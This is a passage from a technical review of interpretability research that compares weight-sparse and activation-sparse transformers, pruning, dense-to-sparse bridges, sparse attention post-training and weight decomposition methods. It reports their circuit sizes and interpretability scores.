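A rule predicts when a weight matters, but not what the weight does in those cases. For example, the rule for "import" and "from" had a recovery of 100%, so it covers nearly everything the weight contributes to the loss. But it doesn't show which next tokens the weight makes more likely, or how the neuron combines the weight's input with its other inputs. To explain the computation, a researcher would still have to follow the neuron's output through the later layers.

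Testing one weight at a time also can't show how weights work together. If two weights do the same job, zeroing either one may have little effect because the other still does it. Both could fail the test even though removing them together would damage the model.

Most of the rules check only a single token, for example whether it is a digit or belongs to a short list. Fewer also check the token next to it, and even the longer rules rarely use more than two or three neighbouring tokens. The researchers found no rules that track something across a prompt, such as whether the text is inside an open string. Such rules are hard to write in the format they chose, and the format can't express rules about meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person.

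The rule's format strongly affected the score for one weight in the quote circuit, which makes a closing quote less likely while a string is still open. When the rule could check only the current token, the best score was −0.98, because a quotation mark alone isn't enough to tell whether it opens or closes a string. A negative score means that restoring the weight where the rule held made the predictions worse than leaving it at zero everywhere. When the rule could look back up to eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83.

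Some weights in the same circuit failed even with this context. Several reading weights of the two neurons that detect quotes scored close to 1, but others scored 0.00 and 0.34. Gao and colleagues could explain how the circuit closes a string, so a low score doesn't show that a weight is impossible to understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reasonably call their rates a lower bound on what the method could find.

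A better format for rules might raise the rates. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) described features from sparse autoencoders in a restricted, structured language, and these descriptions were about as accurate as ones in ordinary English. But they described when features activate, and it is unclear whether the same language would suit weights.

The rates also depend on the language model that writes the rules. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and the share of interpretable weights varied by up to about 30 percentage points. Stronger models generally found more rules, so newer ones might raise the rates further. The order of the four transformers is better established than any single percentage, because it stayed the same whichever model wrote the rules, and also when the researchers changed the threshold or the number of rules per weight.

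Even in OpenAI's model, 85% of the sampled nonzero weights failed the robust test. All of the sampled weights came from MLP blocks, so the rates may not apply to attention.

### Counting the zeros

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim consider a zero weight trivially interpretable because it contributes nothing, so they conclude that the great majority of the parameters in their sparse models have explanations. About 99% of the weights in OpenAI's model are zero. If 15% of the remaining 1% have good rules, then 99.15% of all the weights count as explained.

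This figure would be 99% even if the researchers had explained none of the nonzero weights. It also rises with the model's width. Doubling the width at the same L0 would leave only about 0.25% of the weights nonzero. With the same rules for the same weights, the figure would rise to about 99.8% without anyone learning anything new about the model.

In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao describes weight sparsity as a straightforward way to ensure that interactions are sparse and have no interference weights. The zero weights are therefore still useful, because someone studying the digit neuron can ignore every residual channel except the nine it reads. But this benefit comes from how OpenAI trained the model and would be the same if every rule had failed.

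The number of unexplained weights is a better basis for comparison, because adding zeros doesn't change it. If the robust rates held for all the weights in the two story models, the sparse one would have about 450,000 unexplained weights and the dense one about 1.4 million, mostly because the sparse model has fewer nonzero weights.

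## Choosing between sparse weights and sparse activations

A weight joins two units, so its role is easier to describe if each of those units has one meaning. Limiting the number of weights is meant to make a network's connections easier to interpret, and limiting the number of active neurons is meant to do the same for its units, but neither limit fully solves the problem the other addresses.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Anton Korznikov, Alexey Dontsov and Elena Tutubalina describe a five-layer model with 256 residual channels that keeps at most 8 neurons active per layer on each token. Nearly all its weights are nonzero. It has as many neurons per layer as Gao and colleagues' sparsest models with 2,048 channels, if those models' MLP blocks are four times as wide as their residual stream.

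| | Weight-sparse model | Activation-sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Average number of weights per neuron | 4 | 512 |
| Most neurons that can be active in a layer on one token | 2,048 | 8 |

A single prediction is easier to explain in the activation-sparse model, because at most 40 of its neurons are active on each token, while the weight-sparse model can have more than 16,000 active across its eight layers. The wiring of the whole model is easier to describe in the weight-sparse one, because a person can list all of a neuron's connections. In the activation-sparse model, every neuron has a virtual weight to every neuron in each later layer, which makes 67 million virtual weights for each of the ten pairs of layers. At most 64 of each 67 million connect two active neurons on a given token, but which ones do may change from token to token.

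### Sparser weights also make activity sparser

The best argument for limiting weights is that doing so also made residual stream activity sparser in Gao and colleagues' models. Its channels are rarely exactly zero, so the researchers measured sparsity by kurtosis, which is high when a channel is usually near its average and occasionally far from it. A channel whose values follow a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, while one that is 0 on 99 tokens and 10 on the hundredth has a kurtosis of about 98.

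This may happen because sparse weights reduce the number of neurons that write to each channel, so the channel's value changes on fewer tokens. For example, suppose each neuron is active on 5% of tokens, independently of the others. A channel's value then changes on about 19% of tokens if four neurons write to it, and on more than 99% if 100 do.

Kurtosis doesn't show what a channel means. A channel that is large only on brackets and insect names would score as well as one that is large only on brackets.

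Gao and colleagues also varied the number of nonzero weights, the total size of the model and the limit on activations, one at a time, and compared the resulting models on prediction error and circuit size. A mild limit on activations improved the trade-off between the two, but a tighter limit made the models worse than others on both measures. The researchers also report that weight sparsity let them keep more units active without the units becoming polysemantic.

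One plausible reason for the reversal is that when few neurons can be active at once, each has to be more specialised, so the model needs more of them. Each extra neuron needs nonzero weights to read its inputs and write its output, and if the total number of nonzero weights is fixed, the other neurons get fewer.

This experiment favours weight sparsity partly because of how Gao and colleagues scored it. They measured circuit size by counting edges, and limiting the number of nonzero weights directly reduces that count. A tight limit on nonzero activations could have given neurons clearer meanings and still scored worse on this measure.

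Weight sparsity also applies to the whole model, including the attention heads and the embedding, whereas the limit in *Sparse Transformer* applies only to MLP neurons. The difference in robust rates between sparse and dense models in the previous section suggests that weight sparsity makes single weights easier to explain.

### A model with eight active neurons per layer

Korznikov and colleagues limit the number of active neurons with a top-k rule. Each layer computes all its neurons' activations, keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. They trained 35 models on about 4.9 billion tokens of simple children's stories, with K set to 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited and between 256 and 16,384 neurons per layer. Every 1,000 steps, they restarted any neuron that was active on fewer than 5 tokens in a million. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer and a K of 8, so an average neuron is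 active on about 0.1% of tokens.

To test whether the neurons had clear meanings, they used a method called automated interpretation. It has three steps:

1. Pick 100 neurons at random. For each one, show a language model (here GPT-4o-mini) the texts on which the neuron is most active, and ask for a description.
2. Show the language model 20 new examples, 10 in which the neuron is active and 10 in which it is not. Ask it to tell them apart using only the description.
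3. Average the share of correct answers over the 100 neurons. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Dense, same prediction error as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

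The language model classified about 17 of the 20 examples correctly using descriptions of the sparse model's neurons, compared with 12 using descriptions of neurons from the dense model that predicts text equally well. Extra width explains only a small part of the gain, since widening the dense model eightfold raised the score by 0.06, and limiting how many neurons were active at that width raised it by another 0.20.

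The test probably makes sparse neurons look somewhat easier to explain than they are. The researchers chose the active examples in proportion to how strongly the neuron fired, so weak activations, which are often the hardest to explain, counted for little. One neuron in the fourth layer fires most strongly on the colon or dash in phrases such as "something strange -", just before a story reveals a surprise. At a tenth of its peak, it fires on "It" in a sentence about a character's regret and on "that" in a sentence about a tired prince. The test also checks only when a neuron fires, so a neuron can score well even if no one can describe what it adds to the output.

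The same model has small circuits for single prompts. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it assigns "eat" a probability of 98%. It keeps about 95% of that probability when all but eleven of its MLP neurons are set to zero. Some of these neurons respond to words such as "something", one responds to the character's hunger, and others promote "eat" directly. Forcing the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. Over 16 prompts, the median circuit that met the 95% standard had 12 neurons, though one needed 49 and one prompt had no such circuit within the limit of 50.

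These circuits are not comparable with Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse circuits, because each explains one prompt, whereas a weight-sparse circuit explains a whole task. Each neuron also has 512 weights, so 12 neurons have 6,144, not counting the attention heads, while the entire circuit for closing a string in a weight-sparse model has 9 edges.

### What the extra width costs

The activation-sparse model needs eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense model with the same prediction error, so it has about 4.2 million MLP weights per layer instead of 0.5 million. This increase is far smaller than the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computation that a weight-sparse model needs, although the two estimates come from different models and training texts.

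Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the prediction errors of all 35 models:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by the number of residual channels. To keep the loss constant when K shrinks by some factor, M has to grow by that factor to the power of 0.4. Cutting K from 64 to 8, for example, requires about 2.3 times as many neurons. The researchers take this as a sign that larger models could be very sparse without predicting worse, since mixture-of-experts models already use far more neurons than they run on each token.

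The formula comes from models with 256 channels trained on simple stories, so this is a long extrapolation. The extra neurons also become harder to use. Doubling the width of the researchers' main model to 16,384 neurons per layer raised the share of dead neurons from 3.5% to 22.9%.

In another experiment, they trained a narrower, dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of one sparse layer with 8,192. It did this fairly accurately, but its neurons became polysemantic. Each sparse neuron's activity was spread mostly across about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron combined about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed four unrelated patterns, including body parts after the word "own" and time expressions after "upon".

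Compressing a sparse layer of mostly clear neurons into a dense layer produced mixed neurons, which supports the superposition hypothesis. But the dense layer was trained to copy the sparse one, and a dense layer trained to predict text may divide computation among its neurons differently.

Limiting how many neurons are active can't guarantee that each neuron has a single meaning either. Suppose a model has too few neurons to give two rare concepts one each, and the concepts never occur together. If they share a neuron, its activation shows that one of them is present without showing which, and this still narrows the model's prediction. The limit doesn't discourage sharing, because only one neuron is active for either concept whether or not they share. Making the model wider reduces the need to share.

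Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse model to test sparse autoencoders, which impose activation sparsity after training. They trained one on the outputs of a sparse layer, with the right number of features and the right number active. The cosine similarity between each neuron's writing vector and the closest feature averaged only 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. A clean list of features is therefore weak evidence that the model computes with those features, even when the true units are sparse.

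### Pruning a trained network doesn't make its units clearer

Deleting weights from a trained network does not seem to be enough to give its neurons clearer meanings. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019), Jonathan Frankle and David Bau tested this on image recognition by counting the units that respond to a recognisable concept. Pruning made little difference until more than 90% of the weights were gone. After they had removed 89%, nearly 80% of the units that were interpretable in the original network were still interpretable, though a growing share had switched to a different concept.

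Zhang found the same for vision transformers. In the first version of the study, models with 70% of their weights removed had circuits with about 2.5 times fewer edges, but their neurons were no more specific to particular image classes. The revised version adds a control, a dense model given the same further training as the pruned ones. The first row of the table shows how well a neuron's activation separates one class of image from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The second row shows how widely a neuron's responses spread over classes, so a lower value means a more specific neuron.

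| Measure | Dense | Dense, trained further | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, separation of classes | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Neurons, spread over classes | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.39 | 3.80 |
| Autoencoder features, separation of classes | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | – |
| Accuracy kept after fixing 10% of nodes at their averages | 76% | 74% | 50% | 2% |

The model with 70% of its weights removed has slightly more specific neurons than a control trained further without pruning, though both seem to have less specific neurons than the original model. In another vision transformer, pruning made neurons less specific than in the control. For most of Zhang's measures, the further training mattered at least as much as pruning 70% of the weights.

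The last row shows a different danger. Pruned models looked easier to explain on one common test because they were fragile. The test deletes the pixels that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the model's confidence falls. Confidence fell faster in the pruned models, but it also fell faster when Zhang deleted pixels according to a random map. The explanation's advantage over the random map shrank from 0.18 in the dense model to 0.01 in the model with 90% of its weights removed.

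These results are weak evidence about models trained with sparse weights, which can adapt to the limit during training. Zhang chose which weights to delete from an already trained network by multiplying each weight's size by the typical strength of its input, then briefly retrained the network.

Zhang's pruned models are also less sparse. With 768 residual channels, a neuron keeps about 230 reading weights after 70% pruning and 77 after 90%, compared with an average of 2 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. Zhang suggests training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from scratch, which would separate the effect of sparse training from that of pruning.

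### Whether ordinary neurons are already clear enough

Both kinds of special training would be less useful if the neurons of ordinary models were already good units. Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model, using subject-verb agreement, in which a model continues "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They scored each unit's effect on the answer, kept the highest-scoring units, and fixed the rest at their average values.

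Earlier researchers found that circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues attribute most of this gap to those researchers measuring the MLP block's output after the neurons write to the residual stream, which has no preferred axes. Measuring the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap. About 200 neurons were then enough to perform the task almost as well as the full model, and removing them almost eliminated the model's ability to do it.

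The same method worked on questions that need two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It found 257 important neurons, and the researchers sorted 23 with clear descriptions into six groups, including one for Texas and one that promotes the names of capitals. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's description, but changing those of the sixth, for the idea of a state, did not. In most of 50 similar questions, rescaling one neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

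These results agree with the findings on ordinary neurons by Cammarata and by Shone and Dunlap, described in the first section. They make it less likely that a large dense model needs a limit on activations to have usable units. The dense models that scored 0.605 and 0.667 in *Sparse Transformer* were tiny, and a small language model wrote the descriptions. Larger models and better descriptions might narrow the gap.

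Arora and colleagues needed around 100,000 of the most important edges between neurons to recover 80% of the behaviour on subject-verb agreement. These edges measure one neuron's influence on another for a given input, so their number is not directly comparable with a count of weights. But each neuron in the model has more than 12,000 weights, so following even one neuron's connections by hand is impractical. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

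The case for special training is stronger for sparse weights than for sparse activations. Large dense models may already have cleaner neurons, but nobody has shown that these models' connections are sparse enough to read without choosing a prompt or a task.

### Where the mixing goes

Constraining one part of a network can move polysemanticity to another part instead of removing it. The best-known example is the softmax linear unit (SoLU), the activation function from the first section, which makes the neurons in a layer compete by multiplying each neuron's input by that neuron's share of a softmax over the layer.

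Suppose a layer has four neurons. If a concept has its own neuron, the layer's inputs might be 4, 1, 0 and 0, which SoLU turns into about 3.7, 0.05, 0 and 0. If a concept is spread over two neurons, the inputs might be 0, 1, 1 and 0, which SoLU turns into about 0, 0.37, 0.37 and 0. A researcher who looks only at each neuron's strongest activations would miss the spread-out concept, because its largest outputs are a tenth as large.

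The model then normalises these outputs. A simple version divides them by their root mean square, which gives about 2, 0.02, 0 and 0 for the first concept and 0, 1.41, 1.41 and 0 for the second. The second concept, which is spread over two outputs, now has a signal about 70% as strong as the first, so later layers can use it easily.

*Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a post about the method, describes two tiers of features that result. Features that line up with neurons dominate whenever they are present, and the others have a large effect only when no neuron-aligned features are present. The post's author notes that only three people seem to have judged whether SoLU neurons were clearer, and would like to see the experiment repeated with more.

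Barez and colleagues conclude that a local limit may not remove a network's incentive to compress information, and see this as a reason for limits that apply to the whole network, such as weight sparsity. The argument is good, but weight-sparse models also mix concepts to some extent, as the first section described. Labeling each node separately could miss a concept spread over several of them, much as in SoLU models.

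The top-k rule avoids SoLU's problem because the neurons it suppresses are exactly zero, so normalisation can't amplify them. Mixing can still occur elsewhere in that model. Its 256 residual channels carry the outputs of 40,960 neurons, so the neurons' writing vectors must overlap, and nothing limits mixing in the attention heads. The automated test covers only MLP neurons, so it would not detect mixing in either place.

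### A comparison on equal terms

Gao and colleagues varied both limits but scored circuits, while Korznikov and colleagues scored neurons and trained no weight-sparse models. An experiment that compared the two limits fairly could have five parts:

1. **Train four kinds of model on the same text:** a dense one, one with sparse weights, one with sparse activations and one with both. Use the same number of layers, and apply the limit on activations at the same places in the two models that have it.
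2. **Match their prediction errors closely.** Adjust the width of each model until it reaches the target error. By the formula above, doubling the width lowers the loss by only about 2.6%, so two models whose losses differ by 0.04 may differ twofold in the width they need. Repeat the experiment at three levels of error with three random starts, which makes 36 models.
3. **Score random neurons and channels.** Use automated interpretation, but choose examples evenly from weak to strong activations. Also test whether a description of what the unit adds to the output predicts the effect of removing it. Report dead neurons separately.
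4. **Find circuits for the same tasks in every model.** Use the same search, fix removed nodes at their averages, and prevent normalisation from amplifying what remains. Report nodes and edges separately, because counting only edges favours sparse weights and counting only active neurons favours sparse activations.
5. **Test the explanations on new prompts.** Write an explanation of the same length for each circuit, and give it to people who have not seen the model. Measure how often they predict the full model's answers, including its mistakes.

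The fifth part matters most because neither limit automatically improves that score. If the activation-sparse models had the clearest neurons but explanations of those models predicted no better, their dense connections would be a likely reason. If the dense models scored as well as the sparse ones, neither limit would be worth imposing on these tasks. Models with both limits would also show whether the two limits compete for weights when researchers can widen the model.

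The circuit searches would take a lot of computation. At 256 searches for each model and task, the number Gao and colleagues used, 36 models and 20 tasks would require 184,320 searches. Using six tasks would reduce this to 55,296, but the result would depend more on which tasks the researchers chose.

To save compute, researchers can try the neuron test on existing models before training 36 new ones. Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 of theirs, and the small weight-sparse model with 1,024 channels described earlier was also trained on stories. This trial would show whether the scoring method works on both kinds of model. A difference in scores would not show which limit is better, because the weight-sparse model has fewer layers and was trained on less text.

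## Adding sparse connections to a model already trained

The weight-sparse models in the earlier sections were trained from scratch and are useful only to researchers. The models most people use are dense and already trained. Researchers have tried several ways to get readable connections out of such a model. They can train a sparse model alongside the dense one, fine-tune the dense model until its attention heads pass information between only a few tokens, rewrite its weight matrices as products of sparse ones, or split its weights into components of which only a few matter on any input. Some of these methods express the original model's computation in another form, while others produce a new model that behaves much like the original.

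### Bridges between a dense model and a sparse one

Gao and colleagues start from a trained dense model and train a weight-sparse model with the same number of layers. They also train bridges, which are learned maps that translate activations between the two models, with one bridge before each attention block and each MLP block. A bridge's encoder turns the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, using a linear map followed by a step that keeps only the largest values. Its decoder maps linearly back, so each channel of the sparse model corresponds to one direction in the dense model's residual stream. A bridge is therefore a kind of sparse autoencoder, but its features are the residual channels of a second model that has to compute with them.

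Training adds three terms to the sparse model's ordinary prediction error:

- **Reconstruction loss.** At every bridge, the encoder predicts the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and the decoder does the reverse. The loss is the squared error of both predictions, normalised for the size of the activations.
- **Dense-to-sparse loss.** The dense model processes the text up to one bridge, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes the run. The loss is the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the dense model's own.
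- **Sparse-to-dense loss.** The sparse model starts the run and the dense model finishes it. The loss again compares the result with the dense model's own predictions.

A bridge trained on the reconstruction loss alone could lose information the dense model needs. If the type of an opening quote accounts for 1% of the size of an activation, a bridge can lose it and still reconstruct the other 99%. The dense model would then close the string with the wrong quote, and the sparse-to-dense loss would rise.

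Ideally, any mixture of blocks from the two models would predict text well. A model with four layers has eight blocks, so there are 256 possible mixtures. The two KL losses cover only the runs that switch between the models once, of which there are at most 16. Gao and colleagues describe this as a first-order approximation.

To test the bridges, the researchers used a dense model with four layers. They ran their pruning search on the sparse model and picked by hand a node that was important for the task and seemed to represent one concept. They then made a change to that node and carried it over to the dense model:

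1. Record the channel's activation on the prompt and on the paired prompt with the opposite answer, and subtract one from the other at every token.
2. Multiply the difference by the channel's direction in the dense stream, which the decoder supplies.
3. Add the result to the dense model's activations, scaled by a strength between 0 (no change) and 1 (the full difference).

For example, suppose a channel is 2 at a double quote and −2 at a single quote, and its direction in the dense stream begins 0.1, −0.3, 0. The difference is −4, so at full strength the researcher adds −0.4, 1.2 and 0 to the first three dense channels. The bridges translate activations before normalisation, but the sparse model's nodes come after it, so Gao and colleagues also rescale the bridge by the ratio of the two models' typical activation sizes.

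In one experiment, Gao and colleagues gave the models a double-quoted string and moved the channel for quote type towards its single-quote value. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote, and the rise was steep. In the other, the model had to write a colon after "while True" and a new line after "return True". In a second sparse model, bridged to the same dense one, they found a channel that was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except". They gave the models code ending in "return True" and moved this channel towards its value for "while True". The dense model became more likely to write a colon, but the rise was less steep than for the quotes. They interpret this as a partial edit of the dense model's representation.

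These tests used two hand-picked nodes and one small dense model. They show that a bridge can find a direction with a predicted effect, but not that the dense model's circuit has the same parts as the sparse model's. Bridging still requires training with sparse weights, and the mixed runs add more computation. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training a bridged model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception or refusal, but they have not reported trying this.

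### Closing attention edges by further training

In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026) limit which tokens exchange information but keep the number of weights the same. They define an edge as one token receiving information from another through one attention head. In a dense model every edge is active, because softmax never outputs exactly zero. Penalizing the softmax outputs would make many of them tiny, but information could still pass through those edges.

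They therefore add a gate to each edge. The gate is either open or closed, and the model draws it at random with

probability that the gate from token j to token i is open = σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

where qᵢ is token i's query, kⱼ is token j's key, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the product is 3, the gate is open 95% of the time, and if it is −3, 5% of the time. The head computes its softmax as usual and then multiplies each proportion by the gate. If the proportions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and only the first gate is open, the head outputs 0.6 times the first token's value and nothing from the others.

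The gates use the model's existing queries and keys, so researchers can load the old weights unchanged. Some gates are closed from the start, which disturbs the model, but it recovers within a small number of training steps.

Further training then solves a constrained problem:

minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to prediction error ≤ τ

where τ is a target close to the old model's error. In practice, the weights are adjusted to lower

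expected number of open gates + λ × (prediction error − τ)

while λ changes during training. When the error is above τ, λ rises, and the model concentrates on prediction. When the error is below τ, λ falls, and the model closes more gates. This replaces a fixed penalty, which someone would have to tune by hand. During the run on the larger model, the error jumped at around step 100,000, and the pressure to close gates eased automatically until the model recovered. A tight τ slows training, and a loose one allows worse predictions. Draye and colleagues also add a loss that keeps the new model's predictions close to the old model's, which they found made training more stable.

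| Model | Error before | Target | Error after | Active edges | Time on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22% | 7 days |
| OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters) | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44% | 14 days |

With these increases in error, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token fell by about 2% for GPT-2 and 5% for OLMo. OLMo's scores on standard benchmarks changed little. GPT-2 processed texts of 64 tokens, which have 2,080 possible edges per head because a token can take information only from itself and earlier tokens. If the reported percentage of edges refers to these, fewer than five edges per head remain on average. In a preliminary test on texts of up to 8,192 tokens, a Llama model with about 0.4% of its edges active and a dense version both found hidden facts and passkeys with about 92% accuracy.

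To measure circuit size, Draye and colleagues ranked heads and edges by their effect on the answer, then counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer. The tasks included IOI, the naming task from earlier sections, and predicting a number greater than an earlier one. The circuits in the sparse models had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. On a copying task, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads instead of 61.

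The drop in circuit edges is weaker evidence of simpler circuits than it appears, because the method itself closes most edges. Leaving 0.22% of edges open reduces their number about 450-fold, and leaving 0.44% open reduces it about 230-fold. The circuits' edge counts fell at most 97-fold, so if the task prompts have a typical share of open edges, the circuits take up a larger share of the sparse models' open edges than of the dense models' edges. The reduction in heads is better evidence, because the method doesn't remove heads directly.

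Sparse attention also makes it easier to follow features between tokens. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and traced which attention heads connected one feature to another. The sparse version needed 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of a connection, and analyzing one prompt took minutes instead of hours. On "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the dense model.

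Draye and colleagues then compared the circuits of the dense and sparse versions. On the IOI and number tasks, about 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same, but the overlap between individual edges was only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. The dense GPT-2 directs much of its attention in later layers to the first token of the text, whereas the sparse version gives that token almost none from layer 5 onward.

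The researchers expected further training to "reorganize computation into simpler and more selective pathways" and never intended to preserve the dense circuit, so they don't count these differences as a failure. Their results show that a model with nearly the same ability can work with far fewer edges. They are weaker evidence about how the original GPT-2 performed the same tasks, particularly because that training changed all of GPT-2's weights, including those of the MLP blocks.

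### Rewriting a weight matrix as two sparse ones

Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), the method that Yan and colleagues developed, starts from the old weights themselves. It approximates a dense weight matrix W by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ AB

A new layer of units lies between A and B. Unit i reads its input through column i of A and writes its output through row i of B. A unit that reads 10 channels and writes to 10 others has 20 nonzero weights but affects 100 entries of W, so two sparse matrices can approximate a dense one.

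Yan and colleagues choose A and B to minimise

average of ‖hW − hAB‖² over sampled activations h

with a cap on the total number of nonzero weights in the two matrices. They use activations because the cap makes some error unavoidable, and the error does least harm on inputs that the model rarely sees. Finding the best pair of matrices is computationally intractable, so the algorithm improves A while holding B fixed, then B while holding A fixed. Each round fits the matrix by least squares and keeps only the largest entries.

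A variant minimises the difference between W and AB without using any text. On one GPT-2 matrix, with the number of weights capped at a quarter of the original, its relative error was 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version fitted to activations. But the version fitted to activations predicted text better, so a factorisation can match the original weights more closely and still preserve the model's behaviour less well.

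Factorising a single matrix takes little data. On a GPT-2 matrix, SWD reached a low prediction error after a few thousand tokens, while methods that train a replacement, such as transcoders, needed about a million. Yan and colleagues repeated the test on models with up to 27 billion parameters. At equal prediction error, SWD's circuits had fewer nonzero weights for the same effect on the task.

Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2 was harder because small errors in each layer accumulate. Yan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the nonzero weights on ordinary text and kept the zeros where they were. The table compares the results with those of the weight-sparse model of the same size that they trained from scratch.

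| Version | Nonzero weights (millions) | Text used (millions of tokens) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised GPT-2 | 26.77 | 4.2 | 3.90 |
| Factorised GPT-2, then fine-tuned | 26.77 | 20.6 | 3.44 |
| Sparse model trained from scratch | 26.77 | 2,884 | 3.45 |

The fine-tuned version reached the same error as the sparse model with 140 times less text. This comparison excludes the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, so the saving applies only to researchers who already have a dense model. The two models had circuits of similar size on two of the four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit damaged the fine-tuned version but, as described earlier, not the sparse model.

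Yan and colleagues also tested whether any factorisation would give small circuits. They split one GPT-2 matrix exactly into two dense matrices, in two different ways, and both gave circuits with more edges than SWD did. Counting edges favours sparse weights, however, so this result was likely.

SWD's units are less readable than the neurons in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. In one analysis, Yan and colleagues ranked 9,208 units across GPT-2's 12 MLP output matrices, about 767 per matrix. Each matrix has 2.4 million weights. If SWD keeps a quarter as many, a unit has about 770 connections on average, compared with 4 for a neuron in the sparsest models trained from scratch. The researchers described the units by the texts on which they were most active, rather than by following their connections. Of the six leading units they examined in the circuit for the number task, four responded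 to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or names.

The factorisation is also not unique. Yan and colleagues warn that the units can depend on the sampled text, the starting point and the number of nonzero weights. Fine-tuning makes the result differ further from the original GPT-2, because it trains the factors to predict text rather than to reproduce GPT-2's predictions.

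### Splitting weights into components used on few inputs

Parameter decomposition keeps the old weights and splits them into a sum of simpler parts. In the current form, each weight matrix is

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term is a component, which reads one direction of the input (v) and writes one direction of the output (u). Δ is the remainder, which training keeps small. A component's individual weights are usually nonzero. The method is sparse in that the model needs only a few components on any one token.

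A matrix can be split into a sum of components in many ways, and the inputs determine which split is simplest. Suppose W doubles both of its inputs, x₁ and x₂. One split has a component that turns x₁ into 2x₁ and another that turns x₂ into 2x₂. In a second split, one component computes x₁ + x₂ and adds it to both outputs, and the other computes x₁ − x₂, adds it to the first output and subtracts it from the second. Both splits add up to exactly W. If the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the second split needs one component per input and the first needs two. If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the reverse is true.

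*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes the original version of this method as impractical because it needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. The paper's replacement tests components by removing them at random. The latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds the adversarial removals described earlier.

VPD uses a second network to predict each component's importance at each token, from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each component by a number between its importance and 1, so a component with importance 1 stays unchanged, and one with importance 0 can be anywhere from fully off to fully on. The model's predictions should stay the same whichever numbers the algorithm picks. Other terms in the training objective reward low importance and penalise components that the model uses often, so that one component doesn't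 take on several jobs.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding. They allowed up to 38,912 components, and VPD used about 10,000. On average, 205 of these mattered at each token. Each component has between about 1,500 and 3,800 numbers, so even 205 of them contain at least 300,000.

Switching off the components judged unimportant makes the model noticeably worse. The original model's prediction error was 2.71, and with all the components on, it was 2.72. With only the important ones on, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for importance. The original model reached an error in that range after 8% to 12% of its training. This loss and the weakness to adversarial removals described earlier mean that the 205 components leave out much of what the model learned.

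VPD avoids a known problem with autoencoders and transcoders, which tend to split one general feature into several narrow ones when given more features. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of components available to VPD from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available. VPD also gave a better trade-off than transcoders between prediction error and the number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both on the same objective.

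The components can also capture a computation that several attention heads share. In the model's second layer, one query component and one key component together make tokens attend to the tokens just before them, and both have sizeable weights in several heads. When the researchers removed the interaction between these two components, attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head that had shown it. A circuit made of whole heads would have split this behaviour across several nodes.

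Evidence from larger models is less favourable. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three models and tested whether the components had recognisable meanings. They showed a language model four texts on which a component was active and one on which a different component was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing scores 0.2. The table also shows scores for their own method, Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD).

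| Model | VPD | ASPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.62 |
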